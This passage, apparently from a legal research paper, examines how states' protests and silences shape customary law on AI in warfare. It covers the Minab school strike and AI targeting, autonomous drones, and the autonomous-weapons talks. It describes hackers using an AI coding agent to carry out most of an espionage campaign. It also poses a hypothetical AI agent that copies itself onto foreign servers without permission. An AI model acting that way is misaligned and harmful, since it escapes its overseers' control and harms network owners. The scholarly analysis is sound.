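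Shany and Cohen's survey also leans towards Western governments, which they quoted at length because these states have a reputation for taking international law seriously. Worldwide, most governments did not take a definite side, and more opposed the attack than supported it. "Forgiving" therefore fairly describes the reactions of several American allies, but not those of the world as a whole. Shany and Cohen rightly point out that some of the states condemning this attack had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Such inconsistency makes a protest less convincing as a statement of principle, but the protesting state still cannot be counted as having agreed.

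Germany, unusually, explained why it was withholding a legal judgement. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect, that years of appeals and sanctions had not changed Iran's behaviour, and that this was not the time to "lecture" allies whose goals Germany largely shared. None of these reasons implies that the attack was lawful, so citing Germany as having acquiesced would mean ignoring its own explanation.

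German lawyers disagreed about the effect of such restraint. *Rechtsansichten hinsichtlich der US-amerikanischen und israelischen Militärangriffe gegen den Iran* (2026) is a collection of scholars' views by the German parliament's research service. In it, Leon Seidl of the Max Planck Institute thought the lack of European condemnation suggested that these states no longer considered the ban on force relevant. Dominik Steiger of the Technical University of Dresden replied that breaches alone do not call a rule into question, although the law can change if states increasingly recognise new exceptions as permissible. Andreas Paulus, a former constitutional judge, had said in June 2025 that reinterpreting rules of this rank would need universal confirmation, which he did not see.

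Seidl may be right about the political signal, but Steiger and Paulus describe the legal test more accurately. A list of governments that stayed silent would not meet that test.

### How a count goes wrong

The date a researcher stops collecting reactions can change the result. On 28 February France joined a statement that did not address the law, but within days it was criticising the attack on legal grounds. Italy also took a position only after a delay. A researcher counting reactions on the first afternoon would have recorded both as silent on the law. Because the law allows states a reasonable time to respond, an early tally is useful as news but should not be used to show acquiescence.

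Researchers must also decide who speaks for a state. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law, while its defence minister called it "absolutely justified" and left the legal question to lawyers. The foreign minister's statement should normally carry more weight on international law, but a quick survey might quote only one of them. Similarly, Shany and Cohen list NATO's secretary general among the attack's supporters, but that does not show that every NATO member supported it, and Spain did not.

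Where researchers look also affects which states appear silent. Azaria mentions deliberate neglect of some states' practice, as well as the difficulty of finding documents, and warns that presuming a state was silent can amount to "silencing" it.

These errors weaken a finding that no state objected more than a finding that some did. Nearly two hundred governments could have objected, and a search supports a finding of silence only for the sources it covered, whereas the objections themselves are enough to show that some states protested. Counts are therefore much better evidence against acquiescence than for it, and Schweiger's conclusion is safer than a finding of no protests from an equally large study would have been.

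A tally can also show whether the states that took a position come from different regions and include those most affected, but it cannot explain why the other states took none. Researchers can make their counts more useful by publishing what they searched, separating states with no recorded statement from states they did not check, and counting political support separately from legal approval. Just Security did all three in its survey of reactions to the Syria strikes, so a reader who disagrees with its categories can recount.

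## How states have reacted to incidents involving AI

Many AI red lines concern the means of an attack, not the harm it does. A protest helps establish such a red line in customary law only if it objects to how the attacker used AI, and a government can seldom make that objection unless it knows what the AI did.

Four incidents since 2020 have raised this problem. The most informative is the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because dozens of governments discussed it in a single debate. The others are a drone attack in Libya, Israel's choice of targets in Gaza, and a cyber-espionage campaign that an American company attributed to China.

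### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m., while classes were under way. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The number of deaths is still uncertain. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iran's foreign minister has said more than 175.

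The United States has never given a full account of the missile attack on an elementary school in Iran. In March, the US and Israel both denied responsibility, according to JURIST's *UN decries missile attack on Iran elementary school in emergency debate* (2026). But US officials said they were investigating, and a UN expert reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile had struck the school. In September, the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's findings. Newsweek reported that the findings remained unpublished in late November.

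Information about AI's role comes from journalists and former officials. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and includes language models such as Claude and Grok. US forces reportedly attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the campaign, including 2,000 that Grok had generated. The military's target database was out of date, and analysts had reportedly questioned the school's classification years earlier, but nobody corrected the entry. Woodcock and Dorsey think that AI helped turn old information into targets faster than people could check it, but that it did not necessarily create the error.

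EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He no longer speaks for the US government, so his opinion does not represent its position.

These details determine which rule the strike could test. If an officer picked the building from an outdated list without help from AI, the strike has no bearing on AI. If Maven recommended the building and an officer approved it, the strike raises the question of how far a commander may rely on a machine's recommendation. If nobody approved it, the United States did what many proposed red lines would prohibit. Public reports suggest the second possibility, but only the Pentagon could confirm it.

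### What governments said in Geneva

On 27 March the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, held an urgent debate on the strike at the request of Iran, China and Cuba. RTHK's *UN rights council to debate deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the Council had already condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours. The Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Urgent Debate on Protection of Children and Educational Institutions* (2026) counts 55 delegations besides Iran that spoke, three of them for groups of states. Neither the United States nor Israel spoke, and Oman was the only one of the six Gulf monarchies that did.

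The transcript in the United Nations' *Urgent debate on the Protection of Children and Educational Institutions* (2026) records at least thirteen states describing the strike on the school itself as a violation of international law: Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Cuba, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritius, Mexico, Oman, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Venezuela. Mauritius was the most precise, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and listing the treaties and declarations that such attacks violate.

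Others avoided that step. The European Union said that attacks on civilian objects violate humanitarian law, but it did not explicitly apply this to Minab. Britain said it was "appalled" by reports of civilian deaths, then spoke mostly about Iran's human rights record. Japan didn't mention the school. Belgium, New Zealand and Sierra Leone each referred to the US investigation, and New Zealand said it expected the United States to release the results.

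No delegation mentioned AI. The transcript is machine-made, but its mistakes are mostly garbled names and are unlikely to hide a whole argument. Among governments, Indonesia came closest when it said that the attack reflected "a method of warfare we have seen in Gaza", but it meant repeated strikes on civilian infrastructure, not how the attackers had found their targets. Farida Shaheed, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education, came closer when she asked why the US military had used outdated information and who had failed to verify it. But she speaks as an independent expert, and she did not mention AI either.

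Iran had the most direct interest of any state in protesting the attack on the school, but it had little reason to protest about AI. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that forces with the most advanced technology and data systems could not have hit the school by accident, so the attack must have been deliberate. Blaming a targeting program would have weakened that argument by making a mistake seem more plausible.

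Summaries of the debate can also distort a count of states' reactions. The Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue wrote in its summary that a majority of countries had vehemently condemned "the deliberate attack on the school". In the transcript, only Iran, Indonesia and Venezuela called the strike deliberate, and the Centre's sentence closely follows Indonesia's wording. A researcher who relied on the summary would wrongly conclude that dozens of governments had made that accusation.

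This search found no objections to the use of AI at Minab, but it covered only this one debate. A government may have raised the subject in its own parliament, in the Security Council or in private.

### Objections from people who do not speak for states

The Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its findings on 17 September. According to the Associated Press, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, at Minab and Lamerd. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby.

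The White House answered that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither offered a legal defence of the strike. The United States did not argue that a school could be a lawful target in such circumstances, or that a commander who follows a machine's recommendation has done enough to verify it. Under the ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua*, other states therefore have no new legal claim to accept.

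The clearest objection to the technology came from Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights. In the Council's *AI in conflict* (2026), published on 13 November, he warned of algorithmic profiling that turns the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets". He was objecting to the means of attack, which the governments in Geneva had not done. But the commissioner is an independent official, so his view does not count as that of the Council's 46 member states unless they adopt it.

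### What the reactions to Minab can support

The protests in Geneva are good evidence for the existing law of war. The thirteen states come from Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and several are not usually hostile to the United States. Many other delegations named the principles of distinction (attackers must separate military targets from civilians), proportionality and precaution. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it, with no exception for targets proposed by a computer. The protests therefore also reinforce limits on AI-supported targeting, though only indirectly.

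They do not support a separate rule against using AI to choose targets, and the silence about AI does not support a right to do so. The governments had no confirmed account of what Maven did and no American legal claim about it to respond to. Some had reason to wait for an investigation that US officials had promised to complete. Any one of these facts would make it hard to treat their silence as acquiescence.

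The United States has been more open about its use of AI in general. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits AI-supported systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. A government with a modern army can hardly claim to be unaware of the practice. But the American statements are about speed, so other states have to guess what legal limits the United States thinks apply.

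That could change if the Pentagon published its inquiry and argued that the officers had acted lawfully because they relied on Maven in good faith. Other governments would then know the facts and have a specific legal claim to answer, and those with the most at stake would need to respond within a reasonable time.

### The drone in Libya

In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo, reported that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down retreating convoys a year earlier. The convoys belonged to the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar, which the UN-recognised government in Tripoli had driven back. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone that carries an explosive charge, and said that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without needing a data link to a human.

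Many news reports went further than the panel and presented the incident as the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed while operating autonomously, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

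The panel treated the delivery of the drone to Libya as a violation of the arms embargo, but did not consider whether it would be lawful to let a weapon choose its own human target. A government could therefore have used the report to condemn Turkey only for breaching the embargo, and such a protest would not have helped form a customary rule on autonomous weapons.

Silence would be equally uninformative. Security Council members received the report and had constructive knowledge of its contents, but the relevant passage was a few sentences in a document of more than 500 pages, and the facts were disputed. Under the doctrine, the incident shows at most that states knew by 2021 that somebody might already be using such weapons. That gives states a good reason to state a general view of the law, but it is weak evidence that any particular state had accepted anything.

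### Targeting in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and that the army had bombed many of the people Lavender marked, often at home. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000.

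Israel disputed this. Its military said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that its information systems were merely tools for analysts. It added that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

This reply has some legal value, whether or not it accurately describes what happened. Israel defended itself by saying that people checked the targets, not by claiming that a commander may leave the decision to a machine. That implies that a failure to check would need an excuse. The defence confirms the rule much as the American plea of self-defence did in *Nicaragua*, although Israel said that it had complied with the rule, not that an exception applied. The reply supports only a very general duty of human verification, because it does not specify how long an analyst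 must spend or whether 20 seconds could ever be enough.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that month that he was deeply troubled by the reports. He was concerned about the casualties and also objected to delegating life-and-death decisions to algorithms. Like O'Flaherty, he was not speaking for any state.

Many governments protested against the deaths and destruction during the war in Gaza. A lawyer could use a protest as evidence of a rule on AI only if the government also objected to how Israel had chosen its targets. Israel denied that its systems worked as the officers said, so a government that did not mention the systems may have been unsure whom to believe.

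### An espionage campaign run by AI agents

The cyber case differs because outsiders know much about what the AI did but very little about whom it harmed. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

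Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

The first difficulty for customary law is that the accusation came from a company. A company's report can inform states, but it is neither state practice nor a protest. A government would have given evidence of its legal view if it had endorsed the attribution and named the rule that China had broken, but not if it had merely passed the company's warning on to its own network operators.

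Second, Anthropic did not publicly name the victims. The governments whose agencies were attacked may have known and could have protested. Other governments could not tell whether the campaign had affected their territory, and had only a private company's claim about who was behind it. It would be unreasonable to expect a legal response from all of them.

Even a formal protest might have objected only to the intrusion. To help form a rule on AI agents, the protesting state would have had to explain why the automation mattered, perhaps because one small team could attack thirty organisations at once, or because nobody could reliably control what the agents did. Since people approved the main steps, the campaign would not have broken a rule that only required human approval.

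### Bode's account of norms formed in practice

The acting states made hardly any legal claims about these incidents, so the incidents count for little under the doctrine of custom. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that militaries have nonetheless been changing the accepted standard of human control for decades, through the way they design weapons, train people to operate them and use them.

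In a 2023 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Bode treats norms as understandings of what is appropriate, a broader category than law. Some norms come out of public deliberation, such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons, while others grow out of practices that outsiders rarely see. For example, an engineer decides which steps to automate, or an instructor tells a crew when to trust the computer. Each choice looks technical, and nobody has to defend it in public. Over time, the people involved come to regard a smaller human role as normal.

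Bode's main evidence comes from air defence systems, which detect incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. Militaries have been automating these systems since the Cold War because a fast missile leaves a crew only seconds to respond. Crews' work has shifted from finding and selecting targets to supervising software, and in some modes they can only cancel an attack the system is about to make.

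In a 2021 study of air defence, Bode and Tom Watts wrote that to exercise real control, an operator must understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's output. They concluded that automation had made all three harder. One of their examples is the American Patriot system, whose batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A review for the Pentagon found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

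The argument explains how a standard can change while every government keeps saying the same thing. A state can tell diplomats that humans must stay in control while buying a system that gives the human ten seconds to decide. It still uses the word "control", but to describe less human involvement than before.

Bode does not regard this practice as customary law, and the two-part test supports that view. Other states often do not know how a foreign crew trains or what its software leaves to the operator, so much of the practice does not meet the requirement that other states know about it. The militaries involved also have not claimed a legal right to reduce human control.

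### Can hidden practice become law later?

Bode's argument may also have limits. It is difficult to show that officers think a reduced human role is appropriate, rather than unavoidable or convenient. And air defence is a special case, because the incoming missile determines how quickly officers must act. When the United States struck thousands of buildings in Iran within days, the speed of target generation was an operational choice, as Shoker and Dorsey point out. Practices that are acceptable when a missile is seconds away do not obviously carry over to strikes on fixed targets.

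Secret practice could still affect the law, most directly if states disclosed it. If several states revealed that their forces had long attacked targets with only nominal human approval, and argued that the law allowed this, other governments would have a specific claim to respond to. Their silence while the practice was secret would not count as acquiescence. But the systems would already be in service, and the states that owned them would have strong reasons to defend their use. A large stock of AI targeting systems could then hold back a customary ban, as nuclear deterrence did, even though secrecy had helped states build up that stock.

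The practice could also change what existing rules mean, which seems the more likely effect. The law of war asks whether precautions were "feasible" and whether a commander acted reasonably. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if speed and automated ranking become normal, people may start to judge both by that pace. A twenty-second check that would have looked careless to a lawyer in 2010 might look like standard procedure to one in 2035 if every advanced military worked that way. This could happen without any state announcing a new right or giving other states an obvious occasion to protest.

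This danger is real, but the legal argument has a weak point, because a common practice is not necessarily reasonable. A military that cites standard procedure in its defense has to reveal that procedure, and other governments can then object to it. A court would also have good reason to ask whether the enemy caused the shortage of time or the attacker created it by choosing to move faster.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that the same technology can also raise the standard by which others judge an attack, where it makes additional precautions feasible. They cite a US Defense Department report on an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an army exercise. They rightly doubt that saving time means protecting civilians better. But if the tool works, a commander who has it and attacks without using it will find it harder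 to argue that a further check was not feasible.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This expansion could become evidence for either standard, depending on how officers use the software. If the software flags a building that has become a school and a person must then look again, it adds a precaution that other militaries might be expected to copy. If it takes over the checking from analysts, it continues the trend that Bode describes. Other governments cannot tell whether to welcome the change or protest against it until the United States explains who makes the final check and how much time they have.

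## What silence by AI-leading states would do to red lines

In the debate on Minab, China condemned the strike without mentioning AI, and the United States did not speak. Silence from these two governments matters more than silence from most others because they and their companies build many of the systems that red lines would restrict. But a government can be silent about its own act, a rival's act, or its view of the law. These silences affect a rule that bans an act differently from a rule that gives states a right to do it.

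### Four silences

Suppose a leading state uses an AI system to kill people without human approval, and neither admits nor justifies it. If other states find out, the killing counts as state practice inconsistent with a ban. This weakens the case for a ban that is still forming, but under *Nicaragua* it would be a breach of a ban that already exists. The killing does not support a rule permitting such killings, because the state has not claimed a right that others could accept.

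An AI-leading state's silence may help an established ban a little. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from claims over Nazi war crimes. The Court found it significant that no state seemed to have denied that custom required immunity, in a passage the United States quoted in its 2018 comments to the International Law Commission. But the Court already had a body of national judgments in favour of immunity, and nothing comparable exists yet for AI.

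A leading state may also say nothing about a rival's act. If China carried out the killings and the United States did not protest, the ban would lose a weighty statement of opinio juris. The American silence would support a permissive rule only if it reflected a belief that China was legally entitled to act. Washington could have other reasons, such as protecting an intelligence source or keeping the option of doing the same thing. The second reason comes closest to acceptance, but a government can want to keep an option without believing it is legal. New Zealand also told the Commission that silence should count only if the practice had directly affected the silent state. On that view, the United States would not have needed to respond if the victims were in a third country.

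If both states use such systems and neither objects, the ban has to overcome contrary practice by two leading states, which is a bigger obstacle than their silence. A permission is still doubtful, because mutual convenience would explain their silence as well as a belief that the systems are lawful. Belarus suggested a useful test in its comments to the International Law Commission, which is that a state gives evidence that it accepts a rule as law when it follows the rule to its own disadvantage. A state gives up little by tolerating a rival's conduct if it remains free to do the same. The two governments could in theory develop a permissive rule that applied only between them, because Conclusion 16 recognises custom among a limited group of states. But they would have to accept it as law, and it could not take away the rights of the country where the killings happened.

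Finally, a government can take part in negotiations for years without saying what it thinks the law already requires. Its silence contributes no opinio juris to a ban, but it does not support a permission either, because the government has not accepted anyone's act. In a body that decides by consensus, a text passes unless a state objects, so a state that dislikes the text has to speak. Adoption may still prove little. Belarus pointed out that even a consensus resolution may reflect most states' lack of interest, or wording so general that it has few legal consequences.

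### Why blocking is easier

Anyone who claims that a customary rule exists has to prove it, whether the rule is a ban or a permission, and silence normally proves nothing. AI-leading states that stay silent therefore benefit when others try to prove a ban, because gaps in the evidence are enough to defeat the claim. To prove a permission, the AI-leading states would have to show that many other governments' silence met the conditions for acquiescence.

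AI-leading states seldom need that permission. The United States holds that a state may act wherever the law does not restrict it. A government that wants autonomous weapons can therefore rely on the absence of a specific ban, although the general law of war still applies to every weapon it uses.

But prolonged silence is risky for these states. Suppose a hundred governments say every year that custom forbids a weapon the United States owns. Because this is a definite claim that limits American freedom of action, American silence could eventually count as acceptance of the ban under Conclusion 10(3). The United States would also lose the chance to be a persistent objector.

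In October 2018 five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, jointly declared that they did not accept any claim that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributed to customary law. An open objection like this protects a state from being bound by a new customary rule better than silence does, but it also commits the state to a position that voters, allies and rivals can quote.

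### A hypothetical strike

In an invented case, state A sends drones over a town in state B for three days in 2030. The drones kill 40 people selected by software, and no human approves any of the targets. A publishes an account of the operation and argues that it was lawful because the software follows the law of war more reliably than soldiers do. About 100 states, spread across every region, call the killings unlawful because no human approved them. The other 90 or so UN members, including the United States and China, say nothing.

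| Method | A new ban on such killings? | A new right to carry them out? |
|---|---|---|
| ILC Conclusions | Not yet, though one may be forming | No |
| Greater weight for specially affected states | No if only makers count; less clear if states at risk count too | No |
| US position on silence | No | No, but A may not need one |

Under the ILC Conclusions, a hundred statements with only one open objection are strong evidence of opinio juris. The evidence of practice is weaker because there has been only one incident. The protests are verbal acts, which can also count as practice, but most of the hundred states could not build such a system, so the fact that they haven't used one is not evidence of restraint. The United States and China could provide better evidence by deliberately not using their own systems, but unless they explain why, nobody can tell whether they think the law requires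 it. If five more strikes over ten years drew the same protests, the case for a ban would be much stronger, and continued American and Chinese silence might start to count in its favour. A's claimed right fails immediately because so many states have rejected it.

The second method requires the support of specially affected states, as Israel and the Netherlands wanted. If only the makers of such weapons are specially affected, the United States and China could stop the ban by staying silent. If states at risk count as well, B and many of its neighbours join the group, and the silence of the United States and China becomes a gap in the evidence that other states' views might outweigh. Israel's version would still probably defeat the ban, because Israel told the International Law Commission that the states taking part in a practice must be "clearly and decisively" more numerous than the relevant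 states that do not, and a hundred states are barely half of the UN's members. Giving specially affected states extra weight doesn't help A either, since no leading state has endorsed its claim.

Under the test that the United States proposed for Conclusion 10(3), silence counts only if a state kept it out of a sense of legal obligation, so the American and Chinese silences support neither side. The United States would also set a higher bar for practice and would count A's strike as evidence against the ban. Restraint would be hard to use as evidence too, since the United States asked the International Law Commission to stop listing abstention from force as an example of practice because states have so many other reasons to abstain. A could therefore rely on its freedom to act, subject to the general law of war. But if silence proves so little, American lawyers cannot cite other governments'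 silence after US strikes as acceptance of the legal theory behind them.

The Commission's method gives the most sensible result because it neither lets a hundred speeches make law overnight nor lets the United States and China veto a ban without explaining themselves. What those two governments say still matters. If either called the killings unlawful, the ban would gain the support of a state that can build such weapons. If either defended A, the ban would face a serious objection, but the defender would also give its rivals an argument for doing the same, which is a good reason to expect silence.

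### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

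The parties met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Guterres urged them by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

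The proposal failed within the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article published by the advocacy group Lex International, tracks the changes in wording. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still had states negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

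Under the final mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty.

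Russia and the United States were not silent in Geneva. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. But both were objecting to a treaty, which a government can do without saying whether a machine may lawfully kill someone whom no human has approved as a target. Løvold also reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. A delegation can use that explanation to block a text without giving a view of the law.

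China already had a narrow position on record. In 2022 it proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include operating without human intervention throughout a mission and having no means of being stopped once launched. A's drones in the hypothetical might fall outside that definition if A could recall them. A lawyer interpreting China's silence about the strike would have to take this into account.

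The 98 states' calls for a new instrument also do not show that a ban already exists. Campaigners may have underestimated how much one dispute over the draft matters for custom. At one stage the text said that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which would have been a weak promise of new law. But if all 128 parties agreed on a text that codified a duty of human control, they would be acknowledging that the duty already existed, which is better evidence of opinio juris than a call for a treaty. The conference president, Julien Thöni, left room for such a result. He said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it does not forbid but states could regulate.

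### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how widely states support new rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, with 3 against and 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a similar text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 figure was 163 in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

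These majorities are far larger than the one that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in 1961, but the states voted for less. In 2024 they set up a new forum for discussion, and in 2025 they asked the Geneva expert group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. In the hypothetical, the hundred governments that call a particular killing unlawful would contribute more to a customary ban than the 163 that voted for more talks.

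A separate vote on military AI shows how a leading state can oppose a resolution without taking a legal position. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported a resolution in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of AI. Because that objection is to global governance, it does not reveal what the United States thinks the law of war requires.

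### The Shenzhen understanding

While diplomats were still arguing in Geneva, the US government announced an understanding with China on much the same subject. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, in which he calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

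Bessent gave more than one version of what the presidents had agreed. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover attacks of any size. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement. The last two versions leave out smaller attacks, and the last may require a human only at the start. On that reading, A's drones in the hypothetical would comply if an officer had ordered them to take off.

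China's account was more general. It called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

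This is weak evidence of opinio juris, because a finance minister was relaying a conversation between two presidents and spoke of what "should" happen without mentioning the law. In November 2024, both governments' published accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That earlier understanding was firmer, narrower and in writing, but it too was political.

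The Shenzhen understanding could still affect how lawyers interpret a later silence. If China carried out a large attack with fully autonomous drones and the United States said nothing, it would find it hard to argue that the attack had not called for a response, because it had presented China's agreement as a major achievement. American silence would not prove that the attack was lawful, but it would raise doubts about what the two presidents had meant.

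### How an agreed red line can shrink

Silence can do more damage once states have agreed on a red line in general words. Suppose they all accept that "humans must control any decision to kill". One army has an officer study each target. A second gives its officer a minute to approve a list of 200 names. In a third, the officer approves a district and a time of day, and the software chooses whom to kill. All three governments say that a human was in control. If nobody contradicts them, the rule will no longer require much, even though its wording hasn't changed.

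This is easier than creating a new permission, because none of the three governments claims a right to break the rule. Each says it is complying, so other governments may see nothing to protest. If the red line is in a treaty, the parties' later practice can also affect what it means. In its separate 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation, the International Law Commission accepted that a party's silence can count as accepting such practice when the circumstances call for a reaction.

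Silence can more easily change an agreement that has few parties. If the United States or China adopted a loose interpretation of an understanding between them, and the other knowingly let it pass, they might have changed what they agreed. A treaty with 128 parties is harder to narrow this way, because the practice must show that the parties as a whole agree on the new meaning.

A government that has heard only that "a human approved the targets" has not accepted a rate of 200 a minute. States can protect a red line better by making it precise at the start. A rule that an officer must examine the evidence on each person before an attack leaves much less to interpret than a rule about "control", and makes it clearer when states should protest. The precise rule will also be harder to negotiate, and AI-leading states may accept general wording partly because it leaves so much open.

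### When a company crosses the line

Many proposed red lines cover non-military conduct, such as an AI agent copying itself without permission. Suppose that an agent made by an American company copies itself onto servers in ten countries, and the US government neither ordered nor expected it. The copying is not US state practice, and if the company says that it did nothing wrong, it is not making a legal claim on behalf of the United States. Other governments can stay silent for years without accepting anything, because no state has asserted a right.

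A company's conduct becomes relevant to custom when a government gets involved. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's act counts as the state's own if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it. The US government would also create state practice by prosecuting the company, changing its licensing rules, or knowingly deciding to do nothing.

International law already forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, and this rule could apply here. The ICJ applied it in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines and held that it should have warned the ships, even though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. On this reasoning, the ten countries could protest that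 the United States knew the agent was spreading and failed to act. Such protests would help establish what a government must do about dangerous AI systems in its territory.

But a duty of this kind is weaker than most red lines, which are supposed to hold in all circumstances. The duty usually requires a state only to take reasonable steps, so a government that had insisted on testing and responded quickly might comply even though the agent escaped. Custom is more likely to produce a duty to try to prevent such behaviour than a guarantee that it will not happen.

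Company pledges would not count as state practice, even if twenty AI companies made the same one. If the United States made the pledge a condition for releasing a model and China put it into a statute, two states would be following the practice. But even these laws might reflect only domestic policy, which the United States told the International Law Commission is often true of official publications.

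AI-leading states also have a particular reason to stay silent about each other's companies. If the United States protested that China had unlawfully allowed a Chinese company to release a dangerous model, it would be stating a standard that American companies would also have to meet.

### Making silence more informative

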